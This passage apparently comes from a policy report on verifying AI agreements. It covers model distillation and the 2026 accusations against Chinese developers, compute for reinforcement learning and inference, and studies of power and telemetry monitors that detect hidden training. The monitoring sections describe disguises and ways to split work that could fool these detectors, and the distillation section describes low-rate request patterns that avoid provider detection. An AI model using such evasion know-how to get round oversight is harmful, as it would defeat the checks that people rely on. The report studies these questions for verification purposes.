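The teacher can grade answers as well as write examples. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward when training another model by trial and error.

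There are three main routes, and they differ in what the student's developer receives and in who could keep a record.

| Route | What the student's developer gets | Who could keep a record |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised: a developer distils its own model or permits a customer to do so | Whatever the owner allows, including the weights | The teacher's owner |
| From open weights | The whole teacher, on the student developer's own chips | Only the student's developer, or a company renting it chips |
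| Unauthorised, through a paid service | Text, often without the full reasoning | The service provider and any reseller |

Having the teacher model's weights helps because the developer can then compute the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A student model trained to match those probabilities gets more information from each example than one trained only on the token the teacher picked.

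Anthropic says that leading developers regularly use the first route, distilling their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The third route breaks the provider's terms, but the training is the same.

### What the student costs

Take a student with 70 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of teacher answers. The usual formula gives:

6 × 70 billion × 10 billion ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 100,000 times less than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run used as an example earlier. At the same assumed speed, 64 H100 chips would finish in about two days, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost under $6,000.

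Buying another model's answers could cost a developer far more than training on them. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be five million answers. The developer therefore has good reason to look for cheaper access, and it leaves many requests in the provider's records.

This arithmetic also leaves out the student's own pretraining. Pretraining the student on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with its Llama 3 models, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,500 times as much as the distillation. That is still only about an eightieth of the frontier run, and 5,000 H100s could do it in five or six weeks. A developer can skip this pretraining by downloading an open-weight model to use as the student.

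### How much skill passes over

DeepSeek's 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* compared two ways of training smaller models. DeepSeek used its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, to prepare about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them. It also trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning instead, without a teacher.

| Model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Programming |
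|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The largest student in the table came within ten points of its teacher on all three tests and easily beat the model trained by trial and error. The smallest student kept much less of its teacher's ability. Its science score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a test with four options per question.

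A student model may need few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model solved 8 of 30 maths competition problems before training and 15 after. When trained on all 59,000 examples the researchers had collected, it solved only one more. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so presumably Qwen had already learned most of it and the Gemini examples taught it how to work through a long problem.

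Earlier results were much worse. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed, but tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style and gained little accuracy on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The student models of 2025 started from stronger models and learned from worked reasoning on problems with checkable answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

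In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that a small student model can learn less when its teacher is too far ahead of it in capability. They also found that distillation loses its advantage over ordinary pretraining once the student has enough data and computing power.

So distillation transfers a way of working more easily than knowledge, and it transfers both better to a student model that is already capable. Bad answers are also easiest to filter out in maths and programming. There is little evidence on dangerous skills. In the small OpenAI test described earlier, a stronger model's solutions to hacking puzzles did not make gpt-oss-120b any better at hacking.

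### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026). In its letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved beyond copying a model's reasoning to pipelines that generate data, clean it on a large scale and then train the student model to prefer better answers.

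Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic soon reported larger numbers. In June, it told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers activity up to August, Anthropic accused seven firms. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for four of them.

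| Firm | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded requests from people using its models through other companies' tools |
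| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | June and July | Rotated 273 accounts to extract reasoning and clean it up for training |

The US government backed the accusations in September in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six firms, calls distillation the core of their development strategy, and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

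Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. It says DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and more than six months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek updated both models later, but that doesn't reconcile the agencies' dates. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use.

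Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese government rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to hold back Chinese AI. American companies may also distill Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data.

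Outsiders can't check most of this because the accusing companies hold the records, and those companies compete with the ones they accuse. But OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar methods, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. Distillation probably took place on a large scale, but how much it contributed to any particular model is much less certain.

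The US government acted more slowly than the companies wanted. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, criticised the campaigns in a memo (summarised by ASIS International). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the firms to a trade blacklist, but that by June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation at the time, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. September's advisory made only recommendations. A binding Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November, but it restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, not their use of American models.

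### What a four-month lag can tell us

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index it uses, which combines many benchmarks, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Public benchmarks may understate the gap. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, concludes that the gap on private tests, which developers can't train for, is almost twice as large as public ones show. For hacking and related skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months.

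Distillation could explain the four-month lag, but the lag isn't a reliable measure of how long distillation takes. Chinese firms make many of the leading open-weight models, and Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But a developer that worked independently along the same lines, with less computing, might trail by a similar amount. The lag also depends on how long American companies hold their models back before release.

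These firms also do substantial work of their own. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI was planning a model with about 3 trillion parameters, which would need a large pretraining run whatever data it was later trained on. Z.AI also says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, match models three or four times as large. If the company's claim is even partly true, distillation isn't the only reason the model is good.

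We may learn more about distillation's contribution now that it is getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Z.AI then missed its November target for GLM-5.5. An anonymous source told Reuters (via The Business Times) that this was partly because of better safeguards, and expected the new chip rule to cause further delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards should mainly slow post-training for intermediate releases, while the loss of overseas computing would affect the pretraining of flagship models. Because developers face both constraints at once, a longer lag in 2027 wouldn't show how much of their earlier progress came from distillation.

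Cutting the number of exchanges by 99 per cent may still leave enough for distillation. One per cent of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would be 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models.

### The service as a checkpoint

The student model's training run is as hard for an inspector to find as other fine-tuning, because the job is small and uses ordinary equipment. But when the teacher model is available only through a paid service, the requests have to pass through another company's data centre. That company has commercial reasons to look for distillation even without a treaty.

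Biology has a similar checkpoint. In the 1980s Iraq bought anthrax strains from a culture collection in the United States. Shipping records later showed which strains it had received, but not what Iraqi scientists had done with them.

Account and query records can reveal a campaign. At the peak, the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba each sent a request about every 100 seconds on average, day and night. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists such constant use as a warning sign, along with new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits and groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic also used network addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

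The records can also give early warning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Evidence from a finished training run usually comes too late to give such warning.

A careful distiller can be much harder to detect. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or only five or six requests per account per day. The requests were also real questions from real customers, so neither their content nor the number per account would look odd. Resellers also make detection harder. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers buy logs of conversations other people had through legitimate accounts, so the provider's records show only the original customers.

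Even perfect records of the teacher model's answers wouldn't show whether anybody trained a student model on them, how large the student was or what it learned. A company testing Claude, or building a product on it, may also send millions of repetitive requests, so an inspector would need other evidence to tell such a customer from a distiller.

Under an international agreement, inspectors might have to accept the results of an agreed test that the provider ran on its own servers instead of reading the logs, which contain users' private conversations. As with fine-tuning services, a government could also keep its own companies' distillation out of the logs, so checking them works best when developers in one country are distilling another country's models.

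Once a developer releases a teacher's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the teacher privately, and the developer can no longer hinder distillation by banning accounts or altering the teacher's answers. If the teacher used 50 billion of its parameters for each token, generating 10 billion tokens would take about 10²¹ FLOP, less than training the student in the example.

Governments could still restrict future releases. In October 2026 China proposed adding some AI technologies to its list of controlled exports and began requiring companies to register such exports in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It isn't yet clear what counts as exporting a model.

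## Which later stages still need large data centres?

Fine-tuning and distillation can be small jobs, but large-scale reinforcement learning can fill a data centre, and so can running a model for a very large number of users or agents. An agreement that treated everything after pretraining as too small to inspect would leave out some of the largest computing jobs in AI.

### Learning from millions of attempts

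A large reinforcement learning run repeats the same cycle many times:

1. **Choose tasks.** The developer picks tasks that a program can score, such as software bugs with tests that show whether a repair works.
2. **Generate attempts.** Copies of the model try each task many times, often writing thousands of tokens per attempt.
3. **Score the attempts.** A program runs the tests, or another model grades the work.
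4. **Update the weights.** The training program makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, and the updated model starts the next cycle.

Generating attempts takes most of the time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP if the developer trains on every token. But if the chips reached 5 per cent of their peak speed while generating and 40 per cent while updating the weights, generation, which is inference, would take 73 per cent of the chip time.

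Counting FLOP can also understate the size of the site that reinforcement learning needs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning (1 to 10 per cent in their appendix). Suppose a developer carries out the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run from the earlier example, then reinforcement learning that takes a tenth as many FLOP. At 10 per cent of peak speed, the reinforcement learning would take two-fifths as much chip time as the pretraining, occupying about 96,000 H100s for two months and drawing about 145 MW.

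However, the chips used for reinforcement learning may not all need to be in one place. Copies of the model can generate attempts separately and send back the text, so only the chips that update the weights need fast connections to one another. This weakens the case for allowing only slow connections between groups of chips, a measure that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also suggests. Slow connections would obstruct pretraining, but the separated groups could still do most of the computation for reinforcement learning.

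Those chips would need new weights after an update. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 GB, which would take about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second and 22 hours at a hundredth of that speed. The restriction could therefore still slow a run considerably if it were strict enough.

### How much of the computing is post-training?

Frontier developers rarely publish how they divide their computing, so there is little good evidence on post-training's share. Kourabi and Patel, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January 2026 that the leading developers were focused on scaling up reinforcement learning and that it was producing major gains in capability. They give no figure for reinforcement learning's share of computing in the public part of their article.

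Cursor, which makes programming tools, said it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied. The post's headline extends this to frontier developers in general, but one company's claim about one model can't support that. The comparison also doesn't show how much compute the reinforcement learning took. Reinforcement learning on a modest base model could take more compute than its pretraining did and still take far less than a frontier run.

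The evidence is better on how much of a developer's spending on research computing goes into the final training of released models. Denain and Wu estimate 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax over periods in 2024 and 2025. These figures combine pretraining with post-training. The rest of the money went on experiments, generating synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

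An inspector who looked only for the pretraining runs behind released models would therefore miss most of what these companies spent on research computing. Some of what the inspector missed would be small experiments, but a large unreleased model could matter a great deal to an agreement.

### Serving millions of people

One copy of a small model can run on a single good graphics card. A model with 8 billion parameters, for example, takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. Serving a large model to many people at once takes computing on an industrial scale.

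Take a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token. Suppose 500 million people each receive ten answers a day, averaging 1,000 tokens. The answers alone would take:

2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP a day

That would keep about 116,000 H100s running continuously at a tenth of their peak speed. In 500 days, they would do as much computing as the example pretraining run.

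Agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, can also require many chips when run in large numbers. If 30,000 of them ran at once on the same model, each writing 50 tokens a second, they would need about 3,000 H100s to generate that text, and more to process the files and search results they read. That is a substantial installation, but it has only about 2 per cent as many chips as the example pretraining run.

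OpenAI disclosed that it ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and inference together. That total excludes the computers Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about a quarter. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the time, including around 500,000 on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

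### Getting more from the same model

Another reason inference matters to an agreement is that a developer can often improve a model's results by using more computing on each question. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

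**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time would solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The developer also has to run 50 attempts and needs a way to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program with good tests but much harder for a new scientific theory.

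When a model can already solve a task some of the time, extra inference often improves results more efficiently than further reinforcement learning, according to an essay from Epoch AI. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that it could not solve with any amount of extra inference. In the formula, if *p* is zero, the result stays at zero however large *k* is. The essay says there is little data on how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with scale.

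A state that complied with a limit on pretraining could still get better results from its permitted models by running them for longer or training them further on tasks. Both methods would need large amounts of computing power if the state used them widely.

### Can a monitor tell the work apart?

Suppose inspectors visit a site with 100,000 chips whose owner says the chips only answer users' questions (inference). The inspectors would want to know whether any of the chips are training a model. Training should look different from inference because only training calculates and applies adjustments to the model's weights. In a large training run, the chips also pause together to exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall about once a second.

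Four studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor could detect such differences. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables.

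Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but fitted the monitor only to examples of the declared work, with no examples of training. The monitor then flagged anything that did not match the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

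| Study | What the researchers tested | Main result | Result against disguised training | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detection of the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier | The operator can't alter the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 17 language models, 25 kinds of non-AI work | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Inspectors have physical access to the chip |
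| Kimpson | One H200, one very small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden episodes of training detected | An honest recording of all declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute samples of training detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day for the strongest disguise | The simulation resembles a real site |

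The researchers ran or simulated the work in these tests themselves, including the attempts to hide it, without an outside operator. The power probes and meter could work even if the operator were dishonest, but inspectors would need permission to install them. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need the more secure chips discussed earlier, because the operator could otherwise forge the readings.

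The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The strongest one in the data-centre simulation would require 93 per cent more compute, judging by an experiment on a very small model. A state in a hurry might not want to use such disguises, but one with plenty of spare chips could, and a government would probably search for better ones than a few researchers could devise.

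False alarms would be a serious problem at a large site. If Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 per cent rate applied independently to each of 100,000 chips doing honest inference, about 3,000 would appear to be training at any moment. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the same site would produce more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is very uncertain for busy chips, because the chip in the test was idle for all but about half an hour. A single meter for the whole site avoids multiplying false alarms by the number of chips, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that honest work can trigger it too, such as running a large batch of questions through a model in a regular rhythm.

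None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among the work it tested. If one group of chips generated the attempts and a smaller group updated the weights, a monitor on each chip might classify the first group's work as inference and only the second's as training. Inspectors would then know that training was happening but would greatly underestimate how many chips the run was using. A data-centre meter tuned to a cycle of about one second might also miss the run if the smaller group's signal was weak compared with everything else on site.

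The studies also don't distinguish pretraining from full fine-tuning. Both repeat the same steps, so a few seconds of a chip's power use probably wouldn't show which was taking place. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know how many chips ran and for how long. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power use alone gives only a weak limit on total computation.

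Traffic between chips might help to detect disguised training. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests with several chips, it provided extra clues, and their classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of such training. But using this traffic to confirm that a cluster ran only its declared work is still an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

### Restating the claim by scale

The table below compares jobs from different stages, using the examples in this and earlier sections. All the chip counts are rough illustrations.

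| Job | Stage | H100s | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Pretraining | 145,000 | 100 days |
| Serving 500 million people a day | Inference | 116,000 | Continuous |
| Reinforcement learning with a tenth of the frontier run's FLOP | Post-training | 96,000 | 2 months |
| 30,000 agents at once | Inference | 3,000 | As long as they run |
| Small model with 3.8 billion parameters | Pretraining | 64 | 5 weeks |
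| Distillation into a student with 70 billion parameters | Post-training | 64 | 2 days |
| Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters | Post-training | 8 | 4 hours |
| One copy of a model with 8 billion parameters | Inference | 1 | As long as it runs |

Each stage includes both large and small jobs. Pretraining a small model would be as hard to find as distillation, while large-scale reinforcement learning and mass deployment need sites comparable to those used for frontier pretraining. The two-part claim should therefore divide AI work by size: **states can verify work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months much as they verify the chemical industry, while work that needs only a few chips resists verification much as biotechnology does.**

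This is also closer to the chemical treaty, which sets its thresholds by quantity. The scale limit Baker and colleagues set for their proposals likewise covers both development and mass deployment.

The size of a site is a less reliable guide when an owner can divide the work among several sites. Agents don't need fast connections to one another, so a state could run 30,000 of them across 100 sites of 30 chips each. No single site would stand out, and inspectors would need a good register of chips to notice the total. Frontier pretraining is harder to divide this way.

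Finding a large inference site also doesn't show what the model is doing there. According to the draft superintelligence treaty, it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. Scher and Thiergart note that many rules on deployment would require inspectors to know about every copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that site closely, which could work only for a closed model.

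## How do laws and draft treaties count later modification?

A compute threshold has to specify which work counts toward the total. Suppose one company pretrains a model and releases the weights, and another fine-tunes them. The threshold could apply to the pretraining alone, to all the training together, or to each company's share separately. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether thresholds should cover post-training and inference as well as pretraining.

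Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York, and the MIRI researchers who drafted the superintelligence treaty, have between them tried four ways to count later modification: a ratio to the original training, a running total, coverage of models derived from a regulated model, and a separate limit for post-training.

### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before those duties began to apply, address whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model also becomes a provider.

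According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The afternoon's fine-tuning described earlier took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 50,000 times less, and the distillation example took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, 500 times less. To reach the threshold, a company would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which would take 1,000 H100s two months and cost about $3 million at the prices assumed earlier.

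The Commission's draft would have covered more modifications. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it set a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the distillation example would have exceeded.

Because the final rule is a ratio, it allows bigger changes to bigger models. For the example frontier model, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outside developer with the weights could use 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, far more than all the training of the 70-billion-parameter model, and stay below the threshold. The Commission might still object, since the legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, explains that the Commission judges this case by case and that the one-third figure only creates a presumption.

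If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, Freshfields explains that it must use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses "systemic risk" and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The 70-billion-parameter model is below the size at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its fallback threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the ordinary threshold. The small fine-tuning job would still use far less compute than that.

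None of this applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that anything the developer later does to its own model is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The developer's duties therefore continue, which avoids the problem Hickey raised of deciding when frequent updates amount to a new model.

### A running total in California

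California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

This matters most for large post-training runs. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model would stay at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold.

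If the original model is already above 10²⁶ FLOP, however, any fine-tuning produces a model whose total compute is also above that threshold. The heaviest duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. A company with far less revenue could remove a frontier model's safeguards without taking on those duties.

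### New York's abandoned distillation rule

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to A&O Shearman, it also covered models distilled from them "with similar capabilities". A distilled model could therefore fall under the law however little computing its own training took.

The original law set a minimum cost, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts at $5 million spent on distillation. The example discussed earlier would have cost about $156,000, including the teacher's answers, so the original law would not have covered it either.

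The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law close to California's. Cooley reports that the amendments removed the $100 million test and the distillation rule. A distilled model now counts only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so the rule for counting models derived from other models was never tested in practice.

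An abandoned California bill, SB 1047, would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using more compute than a threshold set by a new state body, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill also defined "post-training modification" broadly, to include removing safeguards, giving a model access to tools and combining it with other software. Connecting a model to a web browser takes no training, so it would not count toward any of the compute thresholds in this section.

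### A separate limit in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has much lower limits because it aims to halt progress towards more capable AI, whereas the three laws regulate companies that continue to develop it. The draft would:

- ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP
- ban any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP.

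The post-training limit is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. The drafters accept that nobody can stop people using those weights, but they think states can prevent large modifications. They define any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a state couldn't resume an old model's pretraining and claim the higher pretraining limit. A state also couldn't halve its operation count by switching to 8-bit numbers, because the draft counts every operation at least once in any number format.

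*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Only one of the eight sets a strict limit on post-training.

The table shows how the current rules apply to three jobs. In the large reinforcement learning run, an outside developer uses a tenth as much compute as the frontier model's pretraining. The draft treaty entries apply if all the starting models predate the agreement.

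| Job | EU: does the modifier become a provider? | California and New York: does the total pass 10²⁶? | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | No | No | Allowed without monitoring |
| Distillation into a 70-billion-parameter student, 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | No | No | Allowed without monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning on a frontier model, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | Banned, at 500 times the limit |

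The texts differ only in how they treat the large job. Even the draft treaty, by far the strictest, does not regulate the two small ones.

### Sixteen chips

To enforce its limits, the draft treaty would also restrict hardware. States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to inspectors. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job or share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

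The drafters chose 16 chips partly because that many would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit, even under favourable assumptions. The post-training limit is ten times lower, so on the same assumptions 16 chips would reach it in about 73 days. They would pass the threshold for monitoring after a week. At the slower speed assumed elsewhere in these examples, they would reach the post-training limit in six months. The cluster rule therefore protects the ban on large training runs much better than the ban on large modifications, because an owner could break the post-training limit within months using hardware that the treaty lets people keep at home.

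Finding illegal clusters just above the limit would also be difficult. The drafters think locating sites with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Sixteen H100s draw about 24 kilowatts, far below that level. Sales records would help more, although Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

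### What each method asks of a verifier

| Method | Evidence needed | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the original (EU) | Compute used for both the original and the modification | Small jobs, and very large changes to the largest models |
| Running total (California and New York) | Compute used at every stage, possibly by several companies | Any model with a low total, including one trained on a frontier model's answers |
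| Separate limit (draft treaty) | Compute used for the modification, and whether the starting model was already trained | Runs below the limit, and longer runs on hidden or very small clusters |
| Descent (New York's original rule) | Proof that the developer used a regulated model's weights or answers | Distillation below the minimum cost, and equally capable models with no regulated ancestor |

The separate limit requires the least information about a model's history. If an inspector finds that a cluster has used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to modify an existing model, that is a violation regardless of who made the model or how much compute they used to train it. To apply the European ratio, the inspector would also need to know the original training compute, which developers of closed models rarely publish. Outsiders can estimate it for an open-weight model if they know how many tokens the developer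 trained it on.

Running totals have a similar problem when a model passes through several companies. They also leave out the teacher's training when a developer distils a model, though that training can matter more than anything in the student's total.

Descent is the only one of the four methods that could cover small jobs, because it doesn't have to depend on the amount of computing. It would probably be easier to verify for fine-tuning than for distillation. A fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its parent's weights almost unchanged, so an inspector with both files could compare them. A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, so inspectors would have to rely on the provider's inconclusive records. Without a minimum size, a descent rule would also cover every hobbyist who adapts a regulated open-weight model, and inspectors couldn't check nearly that many people.

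### Duties on companies and promises between states

The European and American rules can rely on weaker evidence than a treaty would need, because governments have legal power over the companies. Regulators can demand training records, courts can order a company to produce them, and a company that lies risks a penalty. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. If a company disputes the one-third rule, the Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what the Act means.

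Domestic lawmakers still care whether outsiders can check who a rule covers. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that California's SB 53 lists "external verifiability" among the factors to consider in reviewing its definitions. But unlike a party to a treaty, California doesn't have to allow for the possibility that the courts are helping a company hide a training run.

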